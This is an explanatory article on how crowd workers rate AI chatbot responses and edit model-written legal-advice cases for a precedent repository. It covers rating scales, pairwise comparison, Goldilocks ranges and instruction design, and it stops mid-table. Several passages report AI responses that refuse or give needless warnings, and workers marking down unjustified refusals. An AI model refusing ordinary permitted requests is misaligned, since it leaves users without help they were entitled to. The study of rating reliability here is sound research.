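# Crowd workers who rate AI responses and edit synthetic cases: reliability and quality control

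## What crowd workers are asked to do, and why

Crowd work consists of small tasks that companies or research groups post on an online platform, where people complete them for a set amount per item. Much of this work produces data for machine learning. For example, workers draw boxes around cars in photographs or type out recorded speech. Some tasks concern the behaviour of AI systems. In these, a worker (here, anyone a project recruits and pays through such a platform) reads a user's message to a chatbot and a possible reply, then judges whether the reply is appropriate. In some projects the worker also corrects the user's message, because a language model wrote it and may have made mistakes.

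Each item is easy enough, but problems arise when two workers read the same answer and one finds it fine while the other finds it harmful.

### How human judgements get into an AI system

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue the text it is given. Continuing text is a different skill from answering people well, so developers train the model a second time on human judgements. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers see two responses to the same message and pick the better one, usually under a broad standard such as "helpful, honest and harmless". Developers call these choices preference data. They could not pay people to judge every response the model produces in training, so they use the preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. They then train the language model to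 produce responses that score highly.

The reward model is usually based on the assumption that the chance of a worker preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$.

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The same formula can estimate the gap in scores from workers' choices. If 60 out of 100 workers pick response A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4. The other 40 may have clicked carelessly, or they may think a chatbot shouldn't give this kind of advice at all. The gap is the same either way, so someone has to decide without the formula whether their disagreement is an error to remove or a difference in values to record.

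Developers can also write a list of rules and have a language model use them to compare responses, a method called Constitutional AI that Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2022. A language model that rates responses in place of a person is called an LLM judge. People still write the rules, and the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo recounts in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) how Anthropic once took suggestions from about a thousand members of the public and condensed them into 75 principles. But rules in ordinary language are vague. Caputo, following work by Kundu and colleagues, points out that a model will give a phrase like "good for humanity" whatever meaning it picked up from its training data, and that developers can hardly tell which meaning that is until they see the system in use.

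Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave a more everyday example at an event that OpenAI published as *Collective Alignment* (2024). Suppose a rule says to consider both sides of controversial political issues, and a user asks how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives. The question involves four Canadian parties. Whoever wrote "both sides" probably had two American parties in mind, and it takes a concrete question to reveal that assumption.

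*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting concrete situations in which users ask an AI system for something and attaching to each a judgement about which kinds of response are appropriate. The system can then consult them when a new situation comes up. Each situation, written as the user's message, is called a case, and a case with an accepted judgement is a precedent. The borrowing from common law is deliberate. The repository is meant to supplement written principles, and because it is separate from any particular model, developers could in theory use it with several.

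Caputo draws on the legal theorist Cass Sunstein to give another reason for asking workers about particular cases. People who would never agree on a principle can often agree on a case. Two people may both want a chatbot to treat a child's question differently from an adult's, but for unrelated reasons. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. If this holds for crowd workers, they should disagree somewhat less when judging a particular answer to a particular message than when discussing principles. Their ratings could disprove this prediction.

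### Building the repository

OpenAI paid for the project. It awarded $100,000 grants to ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop democratic methods for deciding the rules that AI systems follow (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Feng's team chose legal advice as its first subject.

The team started with 33 seed cases. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles, and the team lightly edited some of these for anonymity and clarity. Others came from case studies and case law that the team's practising attorney already knew. In one case, a user wants to get rid of a house guest who has overstayed and turned violent. In another, a user is about to join the board of a local bookstore while owning a lot of stock in a bookshop chain.

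In Feng and colleagues' example case, the user runs a popular mobile game company with millions of players across the United States. The games are free, and the company makes money from small in-game purchases, advertisements and sales of user data. Its terms of service mention the data sales. The user asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. Most were lawyers from the US and the UK, and two were law students. The experts looked at seed cases alongside response templates, which are general styles of answer that the team had observed in OpenAI's models. The paper lists five templates.

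| Response template | What the owner of the mobile game would get |
|---|---|
| Content violation | A warning that the message may break the content policy |
| Refuse to answer | A statement that an AI model cannot replace a professional, with advice to consult one |
| High-level answer without facts | Broad suggestions, such as writing clear terms of service |
| Specific answer with facts | Named laws that may apply, such as the federal act on children's online privacy and California's consumer privacy act |
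| Ask a follow-up question | A question about whether the game is mainly for children or has age restrictions |

Inyoung Cheong, a member of the team, describes these sessions more fully in her dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (2024). Each group saw 20 randomly chosen cases and seven response strategies (a finer division than the paper's five). Each expert chose two to four cases and spent 10 to 15 minutes on them alone, picking a strategy or writing a better one and noting what influenced the decision. The group then debated their choices for about half an hour. Each expert received a $100 gift card for about an hour's work.

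The team wanted a list of dimensions, meaning features of a case that affect which response is appropriate. For the mobile game, the experts named where the company operates, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects, whether the ad providers also collect data, and the wording of the terms of service. The team reported 28 dimensions across all the workshops in a poster by Feng and colleagues, and 25 in Cheong's later analysis.

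Feng and colleagues use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write synthetic cases. They give it a starter case, one dimension and a number called the step size, which sets how many new cases the model writes and how finely they differ. Starting from the mobile game, with the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices" and a step size of three, GPT-4 produced a version in which the ad providers collect no data, one in which they collect data but don't share it, and one in which they share it with the company. The project's page at the University of Washington describes the method slightly differently, with the model receiving quotations from the experts and inferring from them which values a dimension can take.

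The version with data sharing should differ from the seed case in only one fact, but GPT-4 also turned the user from a layperson into someone who already knows which questions to ask, as it did in the other two versions. The user of the seed case asked vaguely what a legal strategy should include or consider or be, while the user of the synthetic case asks how to comply with privacy laws, advertising norms and protocols for user consent. This matters because a user's legal sophistication is itself one of the dimensions in Cheong's list. If workers rate the specific, fact-filled answer as more appropriate here than in the seed case, no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the cause was the shared data or the better-informed user.

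### The two tasks

At this point the public comes in, through two tasks that Feng and colleagues designed for crowd workers.

In the judgement task, a worker reads a case and five responses to it, one from each template. The worker rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it seems to them, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same thing. Each worker therefore gives 15 ratings per case. The project assigns cases at random, and workers can take extra cases for proportionally more pay.

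In the refinement task, workers are given a case to edit. They have the same generation tool that the researchers used and can choose another dimension, change the step size or rewrite the text directly. Feng and colleagues mainly want workers to catch nonsense, which occurs when the model invents details or when someone pairs a case with a dimension that does not fit it. A case that makes sense will still be a weak precedent if it leaves out a decisive fact or if people don't much care how the AI responds.

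The two tasks form a loop. Refined cases go back into the pool to be judged until the project has enough judgements and refinements, though the team was still looking for a way to measure how much is enough. The description of the workflow also doesn't cover what happens to old ratings when a case is edited. This matters because those ratings apply to an answer to the earlier version of the message.

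A precedent thus has two parts, the facts, which come from the refinement task, and the verdict, which comes from the judgement task. Bad editing and bad rating could each do damage on their own, and researchers have started to test separately how the two parts influence a model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests a model with past cases that end in an approval, a denial or no decision, to separate the effect of the recorded outcome from the effect of the facts.

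Feng and colleagues worry that cases on which people take no firm stance make weak precedents. An average rating is not enough to identify these cases. If ten workers all give the refusal a 3 out of 5, the average is 3, and it is also 3 if five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The workers who all chose 3 are lukewarm, and their case is probably useless as a precedent. The divided workers hold firm but opposing views, so a project that discards their case for lack of consensus loses a record of a real conflict. Feng and colleagues suggest a rating method that might help, called Goldilocks, which captures how uncertain a worker is. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, a dissertation at the same university, presents Goldilocks as a way to distinguish different sources of uncertainty.

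Caputo objects to an earlier step, in which experts chose the dimensions along which the synthetic cases vary. The cases therefore differ only in ways that some lawyers already thought important, and groups not represented in the workshops have no say in what counts as a relevant difference. He would rather drop the experts at this stage, let members of the public choose principles, have a model generate applications of those principles, and ask people to judge whether each application fits and explain why in writing. The refinement task addresses a small part of his objection, because workers who can rewrite the text can add a consideration that no expert raised. But they may not do so for a small payment when the tool offers them a ready-made list of dimensions. Dropping the experts also has a drawback in a field like law, where a layperson may not know that the age of the players matters.

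### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Measurement theory distinguishes between reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree, and validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. A worker who gives the refusal a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Friday is unreliable, and so is a crowd whose ratings scatter at random. Ratings can also be reliable but invalid as a measure of sound legal information. For example, a hundred workers could all give the specific answer a 5 because it is long and sounds confident, even though it leaves out the one statute that applies to the game.

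Many crowd tasks have a correct answer, at least in principle, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Decisions under explicit rules come close to this. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, human annotation of 20 precedents matched the label that the case author had derived from the rules every time. Parts of the mobile-game case work this way too, since a lawyer can check whether a law that the chatbot names exists and covers the company. But two careful people who know the same facts can disagree about whether the chatbot should name that law to a stranger, who may act on it without calling a lawyer, because they may give different weight to the user's independence, the cost of lawyers and the chance of a bad mistake.

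Cheong's results suggest that experts could supply a small part of an answer key. None of them chose the bare content warning, and few chose to recommend specific actions. Most votes went to responses that inform the user without telling them what to do, but these votes were spread over several strategies. Experts who used AI more often were also more open to detailed, tailored answers, which makes it harder to treat expert opinion as the truth, because it ties their judgments to their own habits.

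The two groups also judge "appropriate" differently. The experts considered a template appropriate if they had no concerns about showing such an answer to the member of the public who wrote the message, whereas workers rate how appropriate the response is *to them*. A lawyer who approves the follow-up question therefore does not necessarily disagree with a worker who finds it irritating. The worker's irritation is good data if the ratings are meant to record what the public will accept, but mostly noise if they are meant to predict which answers are safe. Nobody can judge whether a rating is valid until the project has decided which of these purposes the ratings serve.

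The project's stated aim leans towards the first. On its page, the team appeals to democratic legitimacy: people who lose a vote can still accept the result if the process was fair and counted their opinion. Workers therefore have a political role as well as a measuring one, because they stand in for the people the system will affect. OpenAI's review of the grant programme contains two warnings about this role. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, so a worker who changes a rating overnight may look unreliable but simply have reconsidered.

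### What the team has published

Feng and colleagues published the crowd workflow as a design, and their paper includes no worker ratings or figures for agreement between workers. Their poster lists finalising and piloting the crowd task as future work. OpenAI's January 2024 review mentions the team's expert workshops but no crowd ratings, and Feng still described the project as ongoing in April 2024. On the project page, the team says it is collecting judgements from the public and tells readers to stay tuned for the results of a pilot study. The page still listed those results as forthcoming in August 2026.

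A related paper, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), has since studied decisions by precedent among both people and models. Cheong's chapter on the project is about the legal experts, and even for them it reports no measure of agreement. The two people who coded the workshop material discussed it until they reached consensus, and Cheong considers a reliability statistic unnecessary for that reason. This practice is common in qualitative research, but readers can't tell how often the two coders disagreed at the start.

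Caputo writes as though the researchers had already asked members of the public to evaluate the synthetic cases and judge the responses. This roughly matches the design, but the paper and the poster do not show that it had happened. Caputo, who has since begun to work with the team, does note that nobody had used the approach to train or align a language model when he wrote. Evidence on how consistently workers rate responses, or how well they repair synthetic cases, therefore has to come from other projects that gave workers similar jobs.

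## The questions and scales on the rating form

For each response in the judgement task, Feng and colleagues first ask, "How appropriate is this response to you?", on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). On the two questions about harm, to the worker and to others, 5 means a very high chance that the response can be "considered harmful".

### Three questions about one response

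A worker can give different answers to the three questions without contradicting herself. Suppose a former contract negotiator reads the specific answer to the mobile-game question, which names the federal act on children's online privacy. She rates it 5 for appropriateness because it tells her what she would want to know, and 1 for harm to herself because she would look up the act before relying on it. She rates it 4 for harm to other people, since many owners of small game companies would treat the list of laws as complete and never call a lawyer. She might rate the refusal 2, 1 and 3, because it neither helps nor harms her but leaves someone who can't afford a professional with nothing.

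The wording also lets workers who agree about a response score it differently. "Appropriate to you" can mean "in your opinion" or "if you had sent this message". A worker who has never run a company may decide that no answer about selling user data could hurt them, and give all five responses a 1 for harm to themselves. The harm questions cover likelihood but not severity, so a good chance of a wasted afternoon could score higher than a small chance of a ruinous fine. The published wording labels only the ends of each scale, so a 3 for appropriateness could mean that the response is mediocre, or that the worker can't tell without knowing whether children play the game.

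Hurried raters can also make mistakes because a 5 is the best score for appropriateness but the worst for harm. Someone who likes the follow-up question and clicks 5 three times has rated it very appropriate and very likely to do harm. Few people hold that view, so the reversed scale also helps identify inattentive raters. If a project averages the scores without looking for such rows, it will report more harm than raters saw.

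Workers may rank responses differently depending on whether they are asked what they prefer or what would be best for the world. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released an OpenAI dataset of judgements on contested questions, in which each worker ranks four responses once by each criterion. In one item, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Of the 14 workers who judged the responses, eight gave the same ranking both times, four changed only which responses were tied, and two changed the order. One of these two ranked the response that defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage first by personal preference but last for the world.

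### The same order, different numbers

Now imagine two workers who both think that the specific answer beats the follow-up question and that the follow-up question beats the refusal.

| | Specific answer | Follow-up question | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous worker | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Strict worker | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the project counts a 4 or higher as appropriate, the generous worker accepts two responses and the strict worker accepts none, even though they would make the same choice between any two responses. Each worker rates every response in a case, so this difference in strictness doesn't change the order of responses within the case. Comparisons between cases are less reliable, because random assignment may give the generous worker the mobile game and the strict worker the bookstore board, which makes the mobile game's answers seem better. These differences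 average out with dozens of workers per case, but often don't with three or four.

A project can correct for this by subtracting each worker's own average. Both rows then become +1, 0 and −1, and the difference disappears. Whether this correction is appropriate depends on why the ratings differed. The strict worker may never give anything a 5, or may think a chatbot should not answer this question at all. In the second case, the correction removes the worker's main opinion from the data.

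A worker who rates five response templates on a five-point scale can rank them without ties only by using each number once. One response must then be rated "very appropriate" and another "very inappropriate", whatever the worker thinks of them. A worker who finds all five tolerable has to give some of them the same rating to score them accurately, which loses part of the order.

### Five forms compared

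The table compares numbered scales with four other ways to collect judgements of the same responses.

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each response on a numbered scale | How good each one seems, so all of them can score badly | The order of responses with the same number | Personal use of the scale |
| Choosing between two responses | Which one the worker prefers | How much better it is, and whether either is any good | Forced choices between near-equals, and effects of position |
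| Ranking several responses | The whole order | The size of the gaps, and whether the top response is acceptable | An arbitrary order in the middle, and effects of position |
| Ranking with an "unacceptable" mark | The order and a cut-off | How bad the marked responses are | Personal ideas of what "unacceptable" means |
| Giving a range on a scale | A rough position and the worker's own uncertainty | The point where the worker would settle if pressed | Habitually wide or narrow ranges |

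Asking workers to choose between two responses is attractive because a generous worker and a strict one would give the same answer. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) reports an advantage for such choices on subjective labels, but it compared them with a majority vote, not with an average of numbered ratings.

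If workers only choose the response they prefer, each choice counts the same whether they care a little or a lot. Suppose model X wins one comparison by correcting a false statement about privacy law, and model Y wins another with a friendlier greeting. In a tally of choices, each model has one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only such choices can systematically find the model people like best overall, because the choices don't show how much one improvement matters relative to another.

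The score gaps in a reward model don't solve this problem, because they reflect only how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. A friendlier greeting that 90 out of 100 workers mildly prefer gets a gap of about 2.2, while a correct law that 60 out of 100 strongly prefer gets only 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a response. Money gives everyone a common unit, but a dollar means less to a rich worker than to a poor one, so workers may still use the scale differently.

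Ranking responses takes less effort than comparing them in pairs, because a single ranking of five responses settles all ten pairs. In best-worst scaling, workers pick only the best and worst items in a small set. With four responses, these two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used repeated rounds of best-worst scaling to produce a robust order, but found the procedure too expensive for large tasks. It instead used the results as a target for judging cheaper forms of direct rating.

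A ranking also hides some inconsistency in workers' judgements. When people compare responses two at a time, they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a worker who has to put all the responses in a single order can't record such a cycle. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured these cycles and other inconsistencies in the choices of qualified human evaluators and found more inconsistency on harder items.

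An "unacceptable" mark separates workers who think a chatbot must not take a position from workers who merely like the other responses better, which a ranking alone can't do. On the beef question, one response tells the user that people should definitely stop eating beef because cows are sentient. In their personal rankings, 12 of the 14 workers put it last or tied for last, and eight of those 12 also marked it unacceptable. The marks are noisy, though. One worker marked all four responses unacceptable, with the explanation "we all deserve good things".

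The order of the responses can also affect choices and rankings, since people may favour the one they read first or last. CoVal assigns the letters A to D to the responses at random for each question. All workers on a question seem to get the same lettering, so this evens out the effect across the dataset but not within a single question. Shuffling the order for each worker would even it out within each question too.

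### When scores and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether rating and comparison forms agree on simple matters, as one would expect. For example, a response rated 5 should beat one rated 4 when people compare the two. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs and chose the better response or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three.

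| Result for a pair of responses | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices agree | 40.6% |
| A tie on one form, a winner on the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found a conflict in about 60% of comparisons, but most of these conflicts involve ties, so the figure, though correct, makes the problem sound worse than it is. Outright reversals are rarer but still common enough to worry about. When both forms produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

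The bigger difficulty is that different people filled in the two forms, so the result mixes the effect of the form with ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others on the same form, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same scoring rule to the table above gives about 63% agreement between scores and choices. The comparison is rough, because two groups of three should agree more often than one worker and a group of three. Still, it suggests that much of the conflict would have appeared even if both groups had used the same form.

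People are not very consistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then repeated the task three days later without seeing their old answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, but only 59% of the time, not far from a coin toss, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small.

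To isolate the effect of the form, researchers would have to give the same people both forms and repeat one of them to measure and subtract the changes due to time alone. Keeping the judge constant is easier with language models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared models' scores for single responses with their choices between two responses and found widespread inconsistency in every model, especially on hard items. The form can therefore change the same model's verdict, but how far this applies to people is uncertain.

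Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicts. The first, which their scores support, is that conflicts are most common when two responses are close in quality. If so, better models could make the problem worse, since workers would more often face two good responses. The second is that people look for different things on the two forms, but the evidence for this is mixed. The paper's abstract describes workers who give denser responses higher scores but prefer accuracy when they choose. In an example that the paper discusses in detail, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response, while the people scoring marked it down.

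The researchers also tried a mixed form, in which workers saw two responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the ranking from these scores conflicted with the ranking from separately collected scores. Perhaps seeing the other response matters more than whether workers give a number or make a choice, but noise would explain the figure about as well.

### Goldilocks and the use of ranges

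The rating form should let workers record when they give a 3 because they are torn between 2 and 4. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) presents a form that does this, for example when workers rate the toxicity of an online comment. Feng and colleagues have suggested using it for the case repository.

1. The worker sees a sliding scale with five to seven comments that other people have already placed, spread as widely as possible from harmless to extremely toxic.
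2. The worker moves a handle up from the bottom of the scale. The nearest examples appear next to the new comment, and the worker stops at the first example that is not clearly less toxic. This is the lower bound.
3. The worker moves a second handle down from the top and stops at the first example that is not clearly more toxic. This is the upper bound.
4. The finished range joins the examples on the scale, so the worker can compare later comments with their own earlier answers.

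A narrow range means the worker can tell the comment apart from almost everything else on the scale. Either crowd workers or the researchers must place the first examples without this help.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately. To see whether examples make people more consistent, they gave some workers a scale with verbal or numerical labels and others a scale with seven examples. Both groups placed each item at a single point rather than a range. The table shows how much ten workers' placements varied, as an average standard error on a scale from 0 to 1.

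| Task | Labels | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| How filling a pictured meal is | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

Examples helped a little for toxicity, where people had no shared scale, but hurt for age, where they already had one. Everyone knows what "40 years old" means, and a photograph of a 40-year-old is a vaguer guide than the number. Appropriateness is surely more like toxicity than age, so a modest gain seems plausible. But part of that gain may come from workers adopting the view of whoever placed the examples, which would make their ratings more consistent but no more accurate as a record of what they think.

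Workers' own earlier answers were less useful as examples, because adding them to the scale had no significant effect on whether workers placed a repeated item in the same spot.

Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the width of workers' ranges and how much workers disagreed when placing the same items at single points. One explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. With food, people disagreed most about the least filling meals, yet their ranges for these meals were no wider than for others. The researchers think each person was confident but had a different idea of what fills them up. A project that treats all disagreement as a sign of unclear items would wrongly class these meals as unclear. Of the pairs in the toxicity task that people could tell apart in direct comparison, this approach classed 43.5% as indistinguishable, compared with 22.1% for ranges.

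Rating ten comments took a typical worker almost ten minutes with ranges and about four with single ratings, including training. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten comments took a little over eight minutes, so collecting ranges still takes less time than collecting both single ratings and comparisons.

The comments in these tests had at most 280 characters. Chen and colleagues expect longer texts to need a different design, and they note that some items only make sense next to others with the same context. Both limits apply to the case repository. A worker can't take in seven pages of legal advice while moving a slider, and a reply about a mobile game's privacy policy is hard to rank against one about a violent house guest.

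### Confident answers and long answers

Workers react to how a response sounds as well as to what it contains, whatever the form. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of workers to score responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in the same responses. Unjustified refusals lowered the overall score most, and much more than false statements did. The tasks were harmless ones, such as summarising news and writing product descriptions, so workers had little reason to accept a refusal. They might be more willing to accept one when the task is to give legal advice.

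Hosking and colleagues also included responses that had been written for a different message. Workers rated these lower over 97% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. But they also marked them as containing more false statements and contradictions, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a reply false, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other ratings. The same could happen with the three questions of the judgement task. A worker who is annoyed by the refusal may score it as both inappropriate and harmful for that reason alone, and the harm scores would then add little information. Giving the questions to separate groups of workers would help, but it would cost more.

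To test tone directly, the researchers had models write in either a hesitant or an authoritative style and hid these instructions from the workers. Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). This alone doesn't show that tone misled anyone, since good responses may also sound more confident. The researchers' own error checks on a set of examples provide stronger evidence. Workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in hesitant responses than in responses in the model's normal style, while the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones. However, the researchers who checked for errors knew what they were looking for.

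Whether a taste for confident prose is an error or a preference depends on what the form asks. It belongs in the data if the form asks which answer people would like to receive. But if the question is whether an answer is likely to harm others, a worker who overlooks a wrong statute because it sounds authoritative has made a mistake, which isn't a value under any theory of pluralism. The problem is somewhat smaller in the sample responses of Feng and colleagues, because the broad answer and the specific one both open by admitting that the AI is not a lawyer. Neither sounds much more confident than the other, though the specific one still seems more authoritative because it names laws.

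The evidence on length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Its authors attributed this partly to ChatGPT's wordy style. Bansal and colleagues found no effect of length: the responses that workers chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. But they capped responses at a short maximum length, and they warn against concluding that people are indifferent to length in general. Workers in the judgement task face much larger differences in length, such as a two-sentence content warning next to a numbered list of legal strategies.

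## Instructions, examples and precedents

Nobody can interpret a worker's ratings without knowing the project's instructions, because the instructions determine whether rewarding a long answer, for example, is a mistake.

### One standard or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask workers for their own view. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply the project's written standard, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues want every project to choose one kind, but they consider neither superior.

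When instructions are prescriptive, disagreement means either that a worker misapplied the guidelines and the label needs correcting, or that the guidelines are unclear about the item and need rewriting. Agreement between workers is therefore a rough measure of quality. When instructions are descriptive, disagreement may be what the project set out to find. There is no written standard to check a label against, so low agreement doesn't show that the workers were careless. Careless workers are also harder to catch, because a worker who clicks at random looks much like one with unusual opinions.

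Both kinds of project are expensive to do well. A descriptive project that wants to represent a population needs dozens or hundreds of workers for each item. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A prescriptive project needs someone to write the guidelines, which can be very long. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. Even guidelines that long leave gaps, which workers fill with their own judgement.

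Mixing the two approaches is worse than using either alone. Suppose a project lists criteria for a good answer, then tells workers to rely on their own opinions. Ten workers judge the refusal that the mobile game owner received, and six approve of it. The other four may have misread one of the criteria, or they may have ignored the criteria and given their own opinion, so the project can't tell whether its guidelines need fixing. Nor can it report that 40% of people object to the refusal, since some of the six may also dislike it and have approved it only because it met the criteria. A majority vote would produce a label that represents neither the project's policy nor public opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue this point without testing it, though the argument hardly depends on experimental evidence.

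They did test how far instructions can change the way workers judge. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the group received | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
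|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. People told to apply "the criteria" had hardly any to apply, and seem to have fallen back on their own views. The posts they disagreed about didn't differ systematically from those the first group disagreed about. So an official-sounding question isn't enough to make a task prescriptive, and only the detailed guidelines did so here.

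This matters for the judgement task, where Feng and colleagues ask how likely it is that a response can be "considered harmful". The form doesn't state the standard that this wording suggests. If workers behave like the group with the short definition, they will answer using their own sense of harm, and the scores will mislead a developer who treats them as a risk assessment.

### AlpacaFarm and HelpSteer3

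Two projects that collected choices between pairs of AI responses used very different instructions. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave workers a guide with an expected reading time of two minutes. It suggests questions to consider, such as whether a response is helpful, natural and accurate, and mentions that a worker might simply like one poem better than another. The list ends with "and so on", and the guide leaves the final decision to the worker's judgement and "your own preference".

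The guidance so far is descriptive, but the worked examples tell workers which response to prefer. In one, the AI has to change the first verb of "I love surfing" to a synonym. One response is "I hate surfing", and the other is a fragment about going surfing tomorrow morning. Dubois and colleagues tell workers that neither is correct but that the first is better, because it is a better attempt at following the instruction. A worker might reasonably prefer the fragment because it doesn't reverse the meaning, but according to the guide that preference is wrong. The researchers also hired the workers who agreed with them most in a trial round, so a worker's "own preference" had to resemble the researchers' preferences.

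A single AlpacaFarm worker matched the majority of three others about 66% of the time. The remaining disagreements must reflect both taste and error, but nobody can say how much of each, because the project invited workers to use their own taste while also screening them for correct answers.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave workers much less freedom in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an Nvidia project. Their guidelines fill several pages and divide the work into steps.

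1. The worker checks a list of flags for requests that nobody should rate, such as those that contain personal data or need very recent knowledge.
2. The worker scores each response from 1 to 5 on five axes: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Every number has a written definition, and checkboxes record specific faults, such as an unwarranted refusal.
3. The worker justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response.
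4. The worker chooses the better response, states how much better it is and gives a reason in 10 to 50 words. The strength of this preference has to fit the gap between the helpfulness scores. "Much better", for example, requires a gap of at least two points.

Wang and colleagues also specify how much different errors should count, which Dubois and colleagues leave open. Suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gives the correct date and city but names England. The first response is rated higher despite having more errors, because the user wanted to know the winner.

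The justifications make disagreements easier to interpret. If two workers choose different responses, a reviewer can see whether one of them missed an error or both noticed it and gave it different weight. Wang and colleagues do not let workers write "I think that", because they want a report about the response. The worker's own attitude to the response matters only in a few places, such as when two responses tie on everything else and she may choose the level of complexity she prefers.

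AlpacaFarm let its workers favour long responses, and they did so 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues tell workers that length should normally not affect the ranking, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter response if two seem tied. This rule is sensible because a long answer can look better than it is. But the researchers chose it, so the data are not evidence that people like short answers.

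The very high agreement in HelpSteer3 doesn't prove that the detailed guidelines worked. Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying ratings and the items on which even the most similar ratings were far apart.

### Case Law Grounding

No matter how long the guidelines are, a worker still has to decide whether a general word such as "harmful" fits a particular case. Chen and Zhang's procedure, Case Law Grounding, replaces this decision with a narrower one.

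1. A program converts each case into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then retrieves the past cases with the most similar numbers.
2. The worker sees the new case next to these past cases and the decisions on them. She marks each past case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or marks that it doesn't apply.
3. The program takes the most common decision among her precedents as her verdict on the new case. If there is a tie, or if she marked no precedents, it uses the decision on the most similar case.

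This is still a prescriptive method, because the worker has to follow a standard that other people set. But the standard consists of past decisions rather than written rules, and she can apply it without putting it into words.

Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with rules alone on two kinds of cases from Reddit. Some came from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The others were comments that moderators of various communities had kept or removed. The researchers chose 48 cases of each kind and made sure they were hard enough that a program copying the decisions on the most similar past cases got no more than half of them right.

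The 156 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd work platform. For each batch of six cases, five workers saw the community's written guidelines and five others saw past cases.

| | Rules | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts: verdicts that matched the community's | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Personal conflicts: median Fleiss' kappa | −0.132 | 0.131 |
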